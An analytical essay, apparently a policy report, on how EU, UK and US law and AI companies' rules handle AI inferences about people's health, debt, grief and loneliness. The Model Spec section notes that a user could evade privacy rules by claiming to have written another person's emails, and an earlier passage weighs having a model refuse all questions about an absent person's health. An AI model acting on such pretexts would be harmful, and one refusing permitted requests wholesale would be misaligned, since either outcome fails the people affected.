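The law professor Daniel Solove argued in a 2024 article, *Data Is What Data Does*, that companies can infer sensitive facts from so much ordinary data that, on a broad reading of the law, nearly everything becomes sensitive. He would drop the categories of sensitive data and regulate according to harm and risk. A broad reading is also impractical, because no shop can get explicit consent for every surname that hints at someone's ethnic origin, and companies tend to ignore a rule that nobody can follow.

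Under a narrow reading, a broker could sell the shopping records of people who buy incontinence pads and leave the buyer to draw the conclusion. The Court may be able to avoid both this result and that of a broad reading, because in Lindenapotheke it relied on the connection between a medicine, its uses and an identifiable person. A gas bill has no comparable connection with dementia, but a bank's prediction that a customer is in decline has one even if the evidence is weak, because the prediction is itself about his health.

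Epsilon's scores are harder to classify. A list of people likely to pay a psychic may well include many people with dementia, but it does not attribute an illness to anyone. A court might well decide that the list falls outside Article 9, although it would be more useful to a swindler than most lists the article covers.

### The household exemption

The GDPR does not apply to a person's "purely personal or household activity". This exemption probably covers the daughter who pastes her father's emails into a chatbot to decide whether he should see a doctor. It does not cover the salesman, because his purpose is commercial.

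The Court has read the exemption narrowly. Lindqvist could not use it because anyone on the internet could read what she had written about her colleague's foot. In 2014 the Court also denied it to František Ryneš, a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street, even though he had put the camera up to protect his family. The daughter might therefore lose the exemption if she posted her father's name and symptoms on a public forum to ask for advice. A private chat with a model is much more like a letter to a friend, though the Court does not seem to have decided a case about such a chat.

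The exemption depends on the kind of activity and hardly at all on the motive. A second daughter who wants her father's house could ask the same question in the same private chat, and data protection law would probably not apply to her either. If she then took his money, the law of theft or fraud would apply, but only after she had her answer.

### Who is responsible for a model's inference

The daughter's exemption does not cover the company behind the chatbot. According to the GDPR's preamble, the regulation still applies to those who provide the means for personal or household processing. Their duties depend on whether they are the controller, as Samaritans was for Radar, or a "processor", which follows a controller's instructions.

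If the salesman's firm buys access to a model for its business, the firm is normally the controller and the developer is its processor. The firm then needs an exception to infer anything about a customer's health, and it is unlikely to have one without the customer's explicit consent. The same would be true of a firm that wanted to protect confused customers from its own sales staff.

The developer of a consumer chatbot is usually a controller itself. A taskforce of European data protection regulators wrote in a 2024 report on ChatGPT that OpenAI could not make users responsible for the personal data they type in. So the developer needs its own exception to process the father's health data, and one is hard to find. He has not consented, his daughter cannot consent for him, and his emails are not public. On a strict reading, the law bars the developer from answering the daughter's question,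 even though she is allowed to ask it.

A court might avoid this result by following a 2019 judgment about Google. The judges held that the ban on special category data applied to search engines, but only within the operator's "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Google did not have to check the whole web in advance and could wait for people to ask it to remove links. A developer could similarly argue that it cannot check every email a user pastes.

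The Russmedia ruling counts against that argument, because the marketplace had to check advertisements in advance. But Russmedia published them and its terms let it reuse them, while a chatbot's answer goes to one person. The developer's position is stronger if it deletes the chat afterwards than if it keeps the father's emails to train its next model.

Until a court decides, a cautious developer could reduce its legal risk by having its model refuse every question about an absent person's health, but then the model wouldn't help the daughter.

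### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt proposed a different approach in their 2019 article *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. They argued that the GDPR gives people fairly good control over the data they provide but much less over what companies infer from it. For instance, someone can correct a wrong date of birth, but it is far from clear how they could correct a prediction.

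Their right would apply to "high-risk" inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage reputations, or that are hard to verify but feed into important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain:

1. why this data is an acceptable basis for the inference
2. why the inference is acceptable and relevant for the intended purpose or decision
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

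People could afterwards challenge an inference that failed these requirements. If a bank screened its customers for dementia, the second requirement would make it explain what it planned to do about the people it flagged, and the third would reveal how many it had flagged wrongly. Phoning a customer to check a payment might meet both requirements, but freezing the account should not.

The proposal's large advantage over Article 9 is that it doesn't need a list of sensitive categories. An inference that someone is lonely is almost impossible to verify from outside, so a company that relied on it for an important decision would have to justify doing so. The same would apply to an inference that someone is in debt, if it could damage their reputation.

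The proposed right, which the EU has not adopted, would do less about secrecy. A swindler will not publish his reasons, and people cannot challenge an inference they have never heard of. Companies would also object to revealing how their models work. And because the right is aimed at organisations, it would not help a father whose daughter had drawn an unreasonable conclusion about him.

### The Digital Omnibus

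In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. A leaked earlier draft would have limited Article 9's protection for most categories to data that "directly" reveals the sensitive fact, undoing much of the OT and pharmacy rulings. The Commission dropped this restriction before publishing the proposal.

It did propose a new exception for sensitive data left over in AI systems. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its own version on 21 October 2026. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that under this version, training data may contain special category data only incidentally, and companies may not collect it on purpose. A company that finds such data must delete it or, if deletion is technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

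Suppose a model learned from an old forum post that a named man has dementia. The exception would let the developer keep the model, provided the developer stopped it from repeating this. The exception would probably not help a developer whose model infers the man's dementia from new emails, because the user asked for that information and it can hardly be incidental.

*Beyond Simplification*, a paper from EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, opposes the Commission's version, which excused companies from removing sensitive data if that took disproportionate effort. EDRi objects that this changes the question from whether a company should process such data to whether removing it is feasible. It is especially worried about profiling systems that infer sensitive traits from browsing or location, because those inferences are hard to find and remove once they are inside a large model.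 It also points to a related proposal that would let companies process sensitive data to check AI systems for bias. A company could infer people's ethnic origin for that purpose and then argue that removing it was too difficult.

The Council's wording, as Cornelißen describes it, seems somewhat stricter, since "technically impossible" is harder to claim than "disproportionate". Much would still depend on who judges what is possible, and the developer knows far more about its model than a regulator does.

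Supporters think the present law wastes effort on harmless data. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) recommended adopting the exception for incidental data and a provision on using personal data to develop and operate AI. CIPL, a think tank that works closely with industry, goes further in *Simplification that Delivers* (2026). It would apply the special-category rules according to "actual use, intent, and risk of harm" instead of whenever a sensitive attribute is present.

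These three tests would give different results. Under an intent test, the rules would not cover a firm that wanted only the best prospects for its next mailing and did not care why they were likely to pay. Epsilon's clients could have described themselves that way. A harm test would cover those clients, and it might also cover inferences about debt and grief. CIPL's proposal would therefore protect vulnerable people much better if harm alone triggered the rules than if a company also had to intend a sensitive inference.

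The provision on AI has attracted more anger than the exception. The Council's text would let companies rely on legitimate interest when they use personal data to develop or run AI. noyb's *AI* (2026), from the campaign group that Schrems founded, calls this "digital expropriation" and describes such processing as automatically lawful. That is probably too strong because, as Cornelißen points out, companies would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, who could also object. But noyb is right that the rule would affect people who have never been an AI company's customers. The father would have the right to object to the use of his emails, but he would have no particular reason to suspect that anyone was using them.

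Replacing names with codes would not free the salesman's supplier from the GDPR either. Under the Council's text, coded data would no longer be personal data for an outsider who cannot identify anyone from it. Cornelißen notes that this would not apply to a company processing the data on someone else's behalf, as an AI developer normally does when a business uses its model.

*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position. The German complaints it describes concern cookies and the lack of an impact assessment, not sensitive data. Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees had published a joint draft in June that largely kept the existing safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (MLex,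 2026).

Rudl expected Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 and then negotiate with the Council. That date now looks doubtful. *Digital Omnibus*, a December 2026 notice from Sweden's main business lobby, Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that Parliament has paused its talks because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, is divided. As of late 2026, Article 9 has not changed.

### American rules that name inferences

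The rules under Colorado's privacy act, in force since July 2023, expressly cover inferences. They define a "sensitive data inference" as one that a company draws from personal data and uses to indicate a person's health condition, religious beliefs, sexual orientation, ethnic origin or citizenship status, among other things. In one example from the rules, location data that may not be sensitive by itself becomes sensitive if a company uses it to infer that someone visited a mosque and to infer their religious beliefs from that.

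This avoids much of Solove's objection, because a gas bill counts as sensitive data only once somebody uses it to assess the customer's memory. But a company can hold the underlying data without giving it special protection, and a thief who steals it can make the inference himself.

| Situation | EU | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| A firm stores emails that hint at memory loss | Possibly sensitive already | Not sensitive on that basis alone |
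| It uses them to label a customer as confused | Sensitive if it indicates a health condition | The same |
| It infers that a customer is in debt | Not on the list | Not on the list |
| A daughter asks about her father in a private chat | She is probably exempt | The act does not apply to her |

Companies covered by Colorado's act generally need consent for sensitive inferences. They don't need it for people over 13 if the purpose would be obvious to a reasonable consumer and they delete the inference within 24 hours of finishing with it, share it with nobody, and use it for nothing else. This exception resembles the earlier suggestion that a bank show its staff a warning during an unusual payment and then delete it, although American banks mostly follow federal privacy law instead. A shop that sent its customers' messages to an outside company's model would probably not meet the sharing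 condition, which rules out sharing even with a firm's own contractors.

The act applies only to businesses that handle the data of at least 100,000 Colorado residents a year, or 25,000 if they make money from selling data. A small sales firm could stay below both thresholds. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, has no such minimum. It covers health information "derived or extrapolated from nonhealth information", including by machine learning, and a company needs a person's signed authorisation to sell it. People can also sue under the Washington act themselves, but someone on a list of Alzheimer's patients would first have to find out that the list exists.

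## Laws that judge the purpose: safeguarding and exploitation

Some laws depend less on the type of data than on what people do with it. British data protection law lets organisations use health data without consent to protect people at risk, and the UK's financial regulator expects firms to notice customers who need help. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, bans AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities.

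### When British law allows an inference without consent

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, including Article 9's ban on processing health data. Schedule 1 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* contains many of the British exceptions, and paragraph 18 covers safeguarding. An organisation can rely on this paragraph if it meets four conditions:

1. It needs the data to protect someone from neglect or from physical, mental or emotional harm, or to protect their well-being.
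2. The person is under 18, or is an adult "at risk".
3. It has an accepted reason for acting without consent.
4. The processing is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest.

It must also have a written policy on how it handles such data.

An adult is at risk if the organisation has reasonable cause to suspect that he needs care and support, that he is suffering or likely to suffer neglect or harm, and that his needs leave him unable to protect himself. A man who forgets names but pays his bills and hangs up on scam callers would not meet this test.

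The Act allows an organisation to act without consent in three situations. The person may be unable to give it, for example because of advanced dementia. The organisation may have no reasonable way to get it, such as when a large payment is about to leave the account and the customer isn't answering his phone. Or asking for it may defeat the purpose, for instance if the son who is taking the customer's money also reads his post.

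Some other paragraphs of the Schedule stop an organisation from going ahead once it knows that the person has refused consent, but paragraph 18 does not. This helps a customer whose son has told him to refuse, but it gives a customer who wants to be left alone less say over who examines his memory.

Paragraph 19 covers financial harm, which paragraph 18 doesn't mention. It lets an organisation use health data to protect the economic well-being of an adult who is less able to protect it because of injury, illness or disability. The same three reasons and public-interest test apply as in paragraph 18. It fits the case of a bank that has noticed one confused customer sending his savings to a stranger.

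It suits a dementia screen much less well. The bank would be assessing the health of all its older customers, most of whom are not in decline. Paragraph 18 covers protecting a "type of individual" as well as a particular person, but paragraph 19 lacks that wording. The bank would also have to explain why it could not have asked thousands of healthy customers for their consent.

The salesman cannot rely on either paragraph, because he isn't protecting anyone. The developer of a chatbot might be able to rely on one when the daughter asks about her father. Her description may give reasonable cause to suspect that he is at risk, and the developer can hardly ask him for consent. But the developer has only her word that she wants to protect him, and a court might not accept that.

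### The 2025 safeguarding ground

An organisation that qualifies for an exception to Article 9 still needs one of the GDPR's general legal grounds. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* added a new ground, "safeguarding vulnerable individuals", which has been in force since 5 February 2026. Its definition of an adult at risk is almost the same as the one in paragraph 18.

Wiggin's *Recognised Legitimate Interest* explains that, unlike ordinary legitimate interests, this ground doesn't require an organisation to weigh its interests against the person's rights, because Parliament has in effect already done so. The government's *Data (Use and Access) Act factsheet* says the government wanted to give organisations outside the public sector more confidence about using data for such purposes.

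The organisation must still show that it needs the data. The ICO's *Safeguarding condition* interprets this to mean that the data must be more than useful, and expects its use to be targeted and proportionate. The organisation doesn't need a diagnosis, but it should record why it thinks the person is at risk and what evidence it has. If the person stops being at risk, the organisation can no longer rely on this ground. For example, a bank that flagged a customer as at risk because of confusion would have to reconsider the flag if a change of medicine cleared up the confusion.

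The law also lets organisations reuse data they collected for another purpose if they need it for safeguarding, as the ICO's *Safeguarding compatibility condition* explains. For example, a bank collects payment records to run accounts, and most customers would not expect it to search those records for signs of confusion. In Nissenbaum's terms, Parliament has decided that this flow of information can be acceptable even when it goes against customers' expectations.

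Like paragraph 18, the new ground doesn't mention money, so a bank worried only about a customer's savings may need another ground. The 2025 Act has a separate ground for preventing crime, and the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) gives the example of a bank analysing transaction histories to detect wrongdoing. The ICO says regulated firms may do better to rely on a legal obligation, since their regulators already require them to treat customers at risk fairly.

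### What the financial regulator expects of a lender

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates British banks and lenders. It issued guidance on vulnerable customers in 2021, and since 2023 its Consumer Duty has required firms to deliver good outcomes for all consumers, according to Covington's *FCA publishes findings on firms' treatment of consumers in vulnerable circumstances* (2025). The FCA groups the causes of vulnerability under health, life events such as bereavement, low financial resilience, and low capability, such as poor numeracy. It expects staff to notice signs of these, but not to diagnose anyone.

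Only four in ten vulnerable customers say they have told their provider about their needs, according to CMS's *FCA* (2025), so a firm that waited for customers to speak up would miss most of them. Simmons & Simmons' *FCA review* notes that some firms already use AI to identify signs of vulnerability. But the FCA found that 49% of adults have at least one characteristic of vulnerability, according to Mortgage Soup's *FCA survey underscores urgent need for action on vulnerability, says MorganAsh*. A bank therefore learns little from a model that only labels a customer "vulnerable". It needs to know what help the customer requires.

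Suppose a customer owes £3,000 on a credit card. Her records show that she makes only the minimum payments, has reached her overdraft limit and has started borrowing from payday lenders. Debt is not special category data, so the bank doesn't need paragraph 18 or 19 to infer that she is in trouble. It could then respond in either of these ways:

| | Forbearance (easing the terms) | A costlier loan |
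|---|---|---|
| What the bank does | Freezes the interest and accepts smaller payments | Lends her £3,000 at 3% a month to pay off the card |
| Monthly payment | £100 | About £108 |
| Time to repay | 30 months | Five years |
| Total repaid | £3,000 | About £6,500 |

The monthly payments are so similar that a worried customer might not notice that the loan costs more than twice as much. The data and the inference are the same in both columns, so a privacy rule about either would treat both cases the same way.

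The FCA's rules require lenders to show forbearance and due consideration to borrowers who are in or approaching arrears, and the Consumer Duty requires firms to avoid causing foreseeable harm. A bank whose own model had flagged a customer as vulnerable could hardly argue that it had not foreseen the harm. The inference therefore adds to the bank's responsibilities, as it should, although this might tempt a cynical lender to avoid making such inferences.

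A firm may identify vulnerable customers without helping them. Tuahene (2026) reports in *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers* that when the FCA asked firms how they adapted their products for vulnerable consumers, many instead described how they identified them. The FCA's review, published in July 2026, drew on a survey of only 38 firms, according to Panayi in *FCA spotlights vulnerability in latest Consumer Duty review*, so its findings may not be typical. But a customer gains nothing if a firm flags her as vulnerable and nobody acts on it, and she still bears the risk that someone will misuse the flag.

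### The EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act bans the sale or use of AI systems that harmfully exploit people's vulnerabilities. An authority has to show that the system exploited a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", that its aim or effect was to materially distort someone's behaviour, and that this caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to.

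The fullest explanation is in the *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, first published in February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say.

Cognitive decline fits the first element well. The Commission points out that older people may have reduced cognitive capacity even without dementia, and long-term mental impairments count as disabilities. Its examples of banned systems include one that targets older people with personalised scams, one that steers them towards unnecessary insurance, and a therapy chatbot that exploits mentally disabled users to sell them expensive medical products.

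A "specific" economic situation usually means something fairly stable, such as extreme poverty, but the Commission accepts that temporary unemployment or over-indebtedness may also qualify. Its example is an algorithm that aims advertisements for predatory financial products at desperate people in low-income postcodes. If a bank's AI system picked the customer with the £3,000 debt for the costlier loan because she was desperate, the bank might well breach the ban. Picking her for forbearance would not breach it, because the Commission excludes banking systems designed to protect and support vulnerable people, provided that they comply with other laws.

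The distortion must be substantial, but it need not be intended. Harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the Commission would judge its significance by how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Cumulative effects also count, so one $20 cheque from a confused pensioner to one of Epsilon's clients might not be significant harm, but twenty probably would be.

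An AI system that scored people as Epsilon's models did could breach the ban even if it labelled nobody as old or ill, because the system's effect is enough. But an authority would have to show that the system exploited age, disability or a specific economic situation. The Commission excludes from the ban targeting based on broad facts such as what phone people own or how much they travel, and a swindler could claim that his system used only such facts.

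It is also unclear whether the ban covers a model that only makes the inference. If the salesman asks a chatbot which customers seem confused and then phones them himself, the chatbot has only selected the victims. The Commission's examples suggest that selecting victims can be part of the exploitation, but a court might still decide that the salesman, not the AI system, distorted the victims' behaviour.

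### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in educational institutions. Emotion recognition is often unreliable, and employees and students are badly placed to object to it. The European Commission considers a system meant to detect burnout or depression among staff illegal even if the employer wants to use it to help them.

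The Act allows exceptions for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission interprets narrowly. The medical exception covers approved therapeutic devices and, for example, tools that help autistic employees or students. The safety exception covers threats to life and health but not theft or fraud. An employer could monitor the stress of someone operating dangerous machinery, but could not use the results to assess that person's work. A system that detects a tired driver needs no exception, because the Act treats fatigue as a physical state.

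The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. A manager who pastes an employee's emails into a chatbot and asks whether she is grieving would not breach the ban, though data protection law would still apply. This is a large gap for language models, which can infer a lot from text alone.

The ban doesn't protect customers either. A call centre may use software to track anger in its customers' voices, though not in its employees'. The salesman could therefore use software to detect sadness in a customer's voice, unless he then exploited it in a way that another part of Article 5 prohibits. The Act does class such systems as "high-risk" and imposes duties such as testing and human oversight. Those duties will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models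 under the microscope* (2026).

### Grief and loneliness

Neither the British safeguarding conditions nor the EU's ban on exploitation mentions grief or loneliness. In Britain, a widow counts as at risk only if she needs care and support and cannot protect herself, and most widows can protect themselves. But an organisation can record that someone is bereaved or lonely without meeting the safeguarding condition in paragraph 18, because neither fact is in itself special category data.

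In the EU the omission is more serious. The Commission concludes that Article 5(1)(b) does not cover "grievances or loneliness" because anyone may experience them. A grievance is normally a complaint, so the Commission may have meant grief, but its reasoning would exclude grief either way. That reasoning is not very convincing, since anyone can also grow old or lose a job, and the Commission accepts that the article covers both.

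It suggests that another ban, Article 5(1)(a), may cover such cases. That ban concerns subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision. The ban would probably cover a chatbot that posed as a lonely man's old friend and talked him out of his savings, but probably not a system that found new widows and sent each an accurate advertisement for an overpriced investment, because that system deceives nobody. If a widow was also old and confused, Article 5(1)(b) might protect her on that basis.

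| | UK safeguarding conditions | FCA's expectations | EU ban on exploitation | EU ban on emotion recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive decline | Yes, if the person is at risk | Yes | Yes, as age or disability | No, since it is not an emotion |
| Debt | Only alongside illness or a need for care | Yes | Possibly | No |
| Grief | Only if the person cannot protect themselves | Yes, as bereavement | Not by itself | Yes, if inferred from face or voice |
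| Loneliness | Only if the person cannot protect themselves | Only indirectly, as a lack of support | Not by itself | Probably, if inferred from face or voice |

### Enforcement, and what an authority has to prove

The EU's bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but authorities began enforcing them only on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office oversees systems whose provider also made the underlying model, as with ChatGPT, and those built into the largest platforms and search engines. National authorities handle most others. A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have fined anyone under the Act for exploiting vulnerabilities.

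There was also little evidence to learn from before then. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) examined 3,791 AI incidents, drawn mostly from news coverage. About a fifth were relevant enough to Article 5 for closer study, but some of the summaries were too short to show whether a ban applied. Most EU countries that took part in the consultation saw no need to change the list of bans, but noted they had no practical experience with the bans.

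Proving harm will be difficult in fraud cases. The European Commission notes that an authority has to connect the AI system to a significant financial loss, and it plans to watch how national authorities interpret "significant". The requirement to show distorted behaviour can also exclude serious abuse. The Commission concluded that the bans on manipulation and exploitation did not cover AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, because these systems don't manipulate the victims into doing anything. A separate ban on these systems took effect on 2 December 2026. By the same logic, Article 5(1)(b) would not cover a thief who used a model to find confused customers and then emptied their accounts himself, although criminal law still would.

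British authorities have to establish a firm's actual purpose, and a written policy is poor evidence of it. A bank could label its dementia flags "safeguarding" and still let its lending department see them. Records of what happened to the flagged customers would be better evidence. The FCA could ask how many of them the bank phoned, how many it offered forbearance and how many lost their credit.

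The FCA has punished lenders on this kind of evidence. In December 2020 it fined Barclays £26 million for how it treated borrowers in financial difficulty, including offering them forbearance they could not afford. But such records may be incomplete. In a review of 725 firms, the FCA found that some had trouble monitoring outcomes for vulnerable customers or tracked only readily available data, according to the trade publication Health & Protection.

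## What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models and users

A regulator can check what a bank did with the customers it flagged, but a model has to answer before the user acts on the information. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop ChatGPT and Claude, try to settle such cases in advance with two kinds of document. One describes how the model should behave, and the company trains the model to follow it. The other lists prohibited uses, which the company enforces mainly by monitoring customers.

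### Training a model and policing its users

OpenAI publishes its instructions for models in the Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes its own in a constitution. Each company also has a usage policy for customers. Someone who uses Claude to choose victims for a scam violates Anthropic's usage policy even if Claude does not refuse.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec covers only the model, while the whole product also includes monitoring and policy enforcement. A model rarely knows a user's full situation, what he intends, or what he will do with the answer. Monitoring can, in principle, cover more than one conversation. A reviewer might notice that a user had pasted in messages from 3,000 customers over sixty chats and asked each time who seemed confused. But by then the user would already have his list of confused customers, and he would lose only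 his account.

Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, the company's Safeguards Team looks for violations and can warn users, restrict their access or close their accounts. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies.

OpenAI usually writes the Spec up to three months ahead of how its models actually behave. It also concedes that training can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, cannot cover every situation, and may teach a model to give good answers for reasons that produce bad ones elsewhere.

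OpenAI keeps changing the Spec. The version of 27 October 2025 contains detailed rules on personal data, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list no change to the privacy rule in the updates of December 2025 and August 2026. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and found the new one "philosophically and practically similar" to the old. So the 2025 rules probably still apply in substance, though their wording may have changed.

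### OpenAI's rules and the father's emails

In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models not to respond to requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online. This is a "root" rule, which no user or business can override. In the examples, the model gives out the office number of Toronto's mayor but not her personal mobile number, and it refuses to collect the home addresses and Social Security numbers of a company's employees. These are all recorded facts, though in one reply that OpenAI marks as a violation, the model plans to guess employees' email addresses from their names and test which ones reach someone. None of the privacy examples involves inferring a person's health, finances or state of mind.

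OpenAI fine-tunes its models to reject requests for private information. In a test published by the American privacy group EPIC, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI all refused at first when asked for a person's home address.

Under a second root rule, the model should translate, summarise, classify or otherwise analyse text that the user supplies, even if the result is sensitive. For example, if a user uploads an alumni directory, the model should return a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers. It should assume that the user has the right to share the text. OpenAI reasons that someone who already has the text gains little from a model that only rearranges it.

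Suppose the daughter pastes in her father's emails and asks whether he is in cognitive decline. She is asking for sensitive information about a person, which the first rule forbids, but also for an analysis of text she supplied, which the second allows. OpenAI wrote the second rule as an exception to the first, so the second should apply. Even then, the model should output only material drawn from the user's text, and it should not "infer missing parts" of disallowed content.

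OpenAI probably wrote this limit with half-finished instructions for making drugs or bombs in mind. Read literally, though, it lets the model extract facts but not draw conclusions from them. The model could list the appointments the father missed but could not conclude that he is in decline. The reason for the exception supports this reading, because the daughter has the emails but not the conclusion.

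However, classifying is on the list of permitted tasks, and a model that sorts emails into "confused" and "not confused" is inferring something, so the text supports both readings. If two root rules actually conflict, the Spec's default is inaction, which here would mean refusing the daughter. Her good motive would not change this, because the Spec has no "good cause" exception for sensitive content.

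The daughter might still get a useful answer under a different rule. Under the Spec, the model should by default answer medical questions with information but no definitive diagnosis. It should tell a user who gets dizzy on standing up about the likely causes and when to see a doctor, but replying "You have orthostatic hypotension" would violate the rule. By analogy, the model could give the daughter a partial answer that lists the signs, names several possible causes and suggests seeing a doctor. A business that builds its own product on the model can switch this default off.

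OpenAI's medical example involves a user asking about himself. A user could therefore get around any rule about absent people by pasting in the father's emails, claiming to have written them, and asking whether anything is wrong with his own memory. OpenAI addresses the same problem in politics by telling the model not to tailor political persuasion even to a user who asks for it, because otherwise anyone could pose as the person they want to manipulate. An equally strict rule for health would probably do more harm than good, because it would shut out people who are worried about their own memory.

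### Why the model may not ask

When a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, OpenAI wants the model to assume good intentions and comply. The model must never ask about intent in order to decide whether to refuse. In the Spec's example, a user asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The model should do the arithmetic without asking whether the user plans to build the bomb, but it should refuse if the user says so.

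There is a decent case for this rule, because a swindler will lie if questioned and an honest daughter will feel accused. But it also rules out some sensible precautions. For example, a model that would refuse to help with some offers couldn't ask a firm what its mailing will offer before ranking the people most likely to respond.

The model can still ask a question that would improve its answer. In the Spec's privacy example, the model declines to give the mayor's mobile number, then invites the user to explain why they want to get in touch so that it can suggest an official channel. Similarly, it could ask the daughter when her father's behaviour changed, since a sudden change is more likely to come from an infection or a new medicine. Someone who barely knew the father would find that question harder to answer, but could make something up.

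The 2026 revision may help in another way. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the revision adds a section on how models should use memories, earlier conversations and information from tools. If a daughter complained last month that her father would not sign over his house, a model with access to that chat has some evidence about why she is now asking about his memory. The evidence is weak, because she could want the house and also be worried about him.

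### The neighbour's insecurities

In one of the 2025 Spec's examples, a user asks for a letter that would turn his neighbour John against the mayor by playing on John's insecurities. Under the Spec, the model should refuse and offer to draft a persuasive letter that is not aimed at anyone in particular.

This example falls under a rule against manipulating people's political views, and the Spec has no equivalent rule for selling. If the user wanted John to buy shares in a nonexistent gold mine, the model should refuse because fraud is illegal. If the user wanted him to buy an overpriced but genuine investment, no specific rule would clearly apply. OpenAI promises in the Spec's overview not to allow its models to be used for "targeted or scaled exclusion, manipulation", but it wrote the overview mainly for human readers, and the model gets it as background.

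OpenAI says spam and scams are difficult to address through the model's behaviour because the harm depends on how someone later uses the text. It handles them mainly at the "system level", with tools such as blocking and monitoring. This makes sense for a bland reminder letter, which a swindler and a dentist could both use, but less so for a letter that plays on a named man's insecurities, because the plan is clear from the request. OpenAI could extend the political rule to selling without having to guess anyone's intent, and this would probably help lonely people with savings more than the existing rule helps voters.

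The new value of care may cover some of this. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected" and following social and professional norms. The father is affected by his daughter's question. But the value is too broad to settle how a model should respond, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and teach little about difficult cases.

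### What Anthropic forbids its customers to do

Anthropic bans "deceptive or abusive practices that exploit individuals", including on the basis of age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It gives predatory lending and abusive debt collection as examples. The wording resembles the EU's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities, but Anthropic does not have to prove significant harm before it closes an account. Because the list is introduced with "including", the ban could also cover exploiting people's grief or loneliness.

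This rule depends on what a customer does, so it separates the salesman from the daughter quite well. Several of Anthropic's other rules depend on the kind of analysis, and they can catch people who mean to help:

| Rule | A protective use it might catch |
|---|---|
| No systems or techniques for inferring emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | A bank looking for grieving customers so that staff can treat them gently |
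| No tracking of people's communications without consent, including through data already collected | A daughter whose AI agent checks her father's inbox every Friday |
| A qualified person must review a diagnosis before anyone relies on it | A daughter who asks for an opinion on her father's symptoms |

Anthropic's rule on emotion recognition is broader than the corresponding EU ban because it isn't limited to workplaces, schools or biometric data. Anthropic presumably doesn't intend it to stop someone from asking whether a friend's message sounds hurt, since that is hardly an emotion recognition system, but a program that sorted thousands of customers' emails by sadness would be.

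The tracking rule exempts anonymised or aggregated data and analysis that people have agreed to, such as fraud detection on a bank account. It has no exemption for relatives or for safeguarding. Reading the father's emails to his daughter once probably doesn't count as tracking. But a British bank that lawfully checked a customer's messages for signs of confusion without his consent might still break Anthropic's terms.

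Anthropic's medical rule covers diagnosing a condition and interpreting someone's symptoms. In a private chat, nobody qualified can review Claude's answer before the daughter reads it. She can avoid this problem by asking for a summary of what has changed and taking it to her father's doctor for review, because the rule doesn't cover general information, summaries or analysis that are not the final recommendation. She would break the rule if she relied on Claude's opinion to take away his bank card.

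Lenders have to follow similar requirements. A bank that used Claude to recommend cutting a customer's overdraft would need a qualified person to review the recommendation and would have to tell the customer that AI was involved. The same probably applies to freezing the interest on her credit card, because Anthropic's requirements also cover setting a loan's rate. Anthropic waives the human review for some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for forbearance. Phoning a customer to check a payment would not need a review.

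Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids using AI agents, which can browse, read files and act for a user, to build profiles of people based on protected attributes, sensitive characteristics or "personal circumstances". Debt, bereavement and living alone are personal circumstances, so this is the clearest rule from either company against profiling people by the vulnerabilities that other rules miss. It makes no exceptions based on purpose, so a charity that used an agent to find lonely pensioners to visit would seem to be breaking it.

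The advice also doesn't fit well with the newer usage policy. That policy bans compiling profiles from several sources only if they are for sale, licensing or disclosure to others without the person's agreement, and only if they also further another prohibited use. Datamasters could have argued that its Alzheimer's list furthered only ordinary advertising. Anthropic's separate ban on misusing health data would be a better reason for closing Datamasters' account.

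### What the constitution adds

Anthropic's usage policy covers what people may do with Claude. To guide Claude's own decisions, Anthropic trains its general-access Claude models using a constitution it published in January 2026. The constitution has few fixed rules, and none about inferring illness, debt or grief. It lists values for Claude to weigh, including privacy and freedom from undue surveillance, access to information, people's autonomy, and the protection of vulnerable groups.

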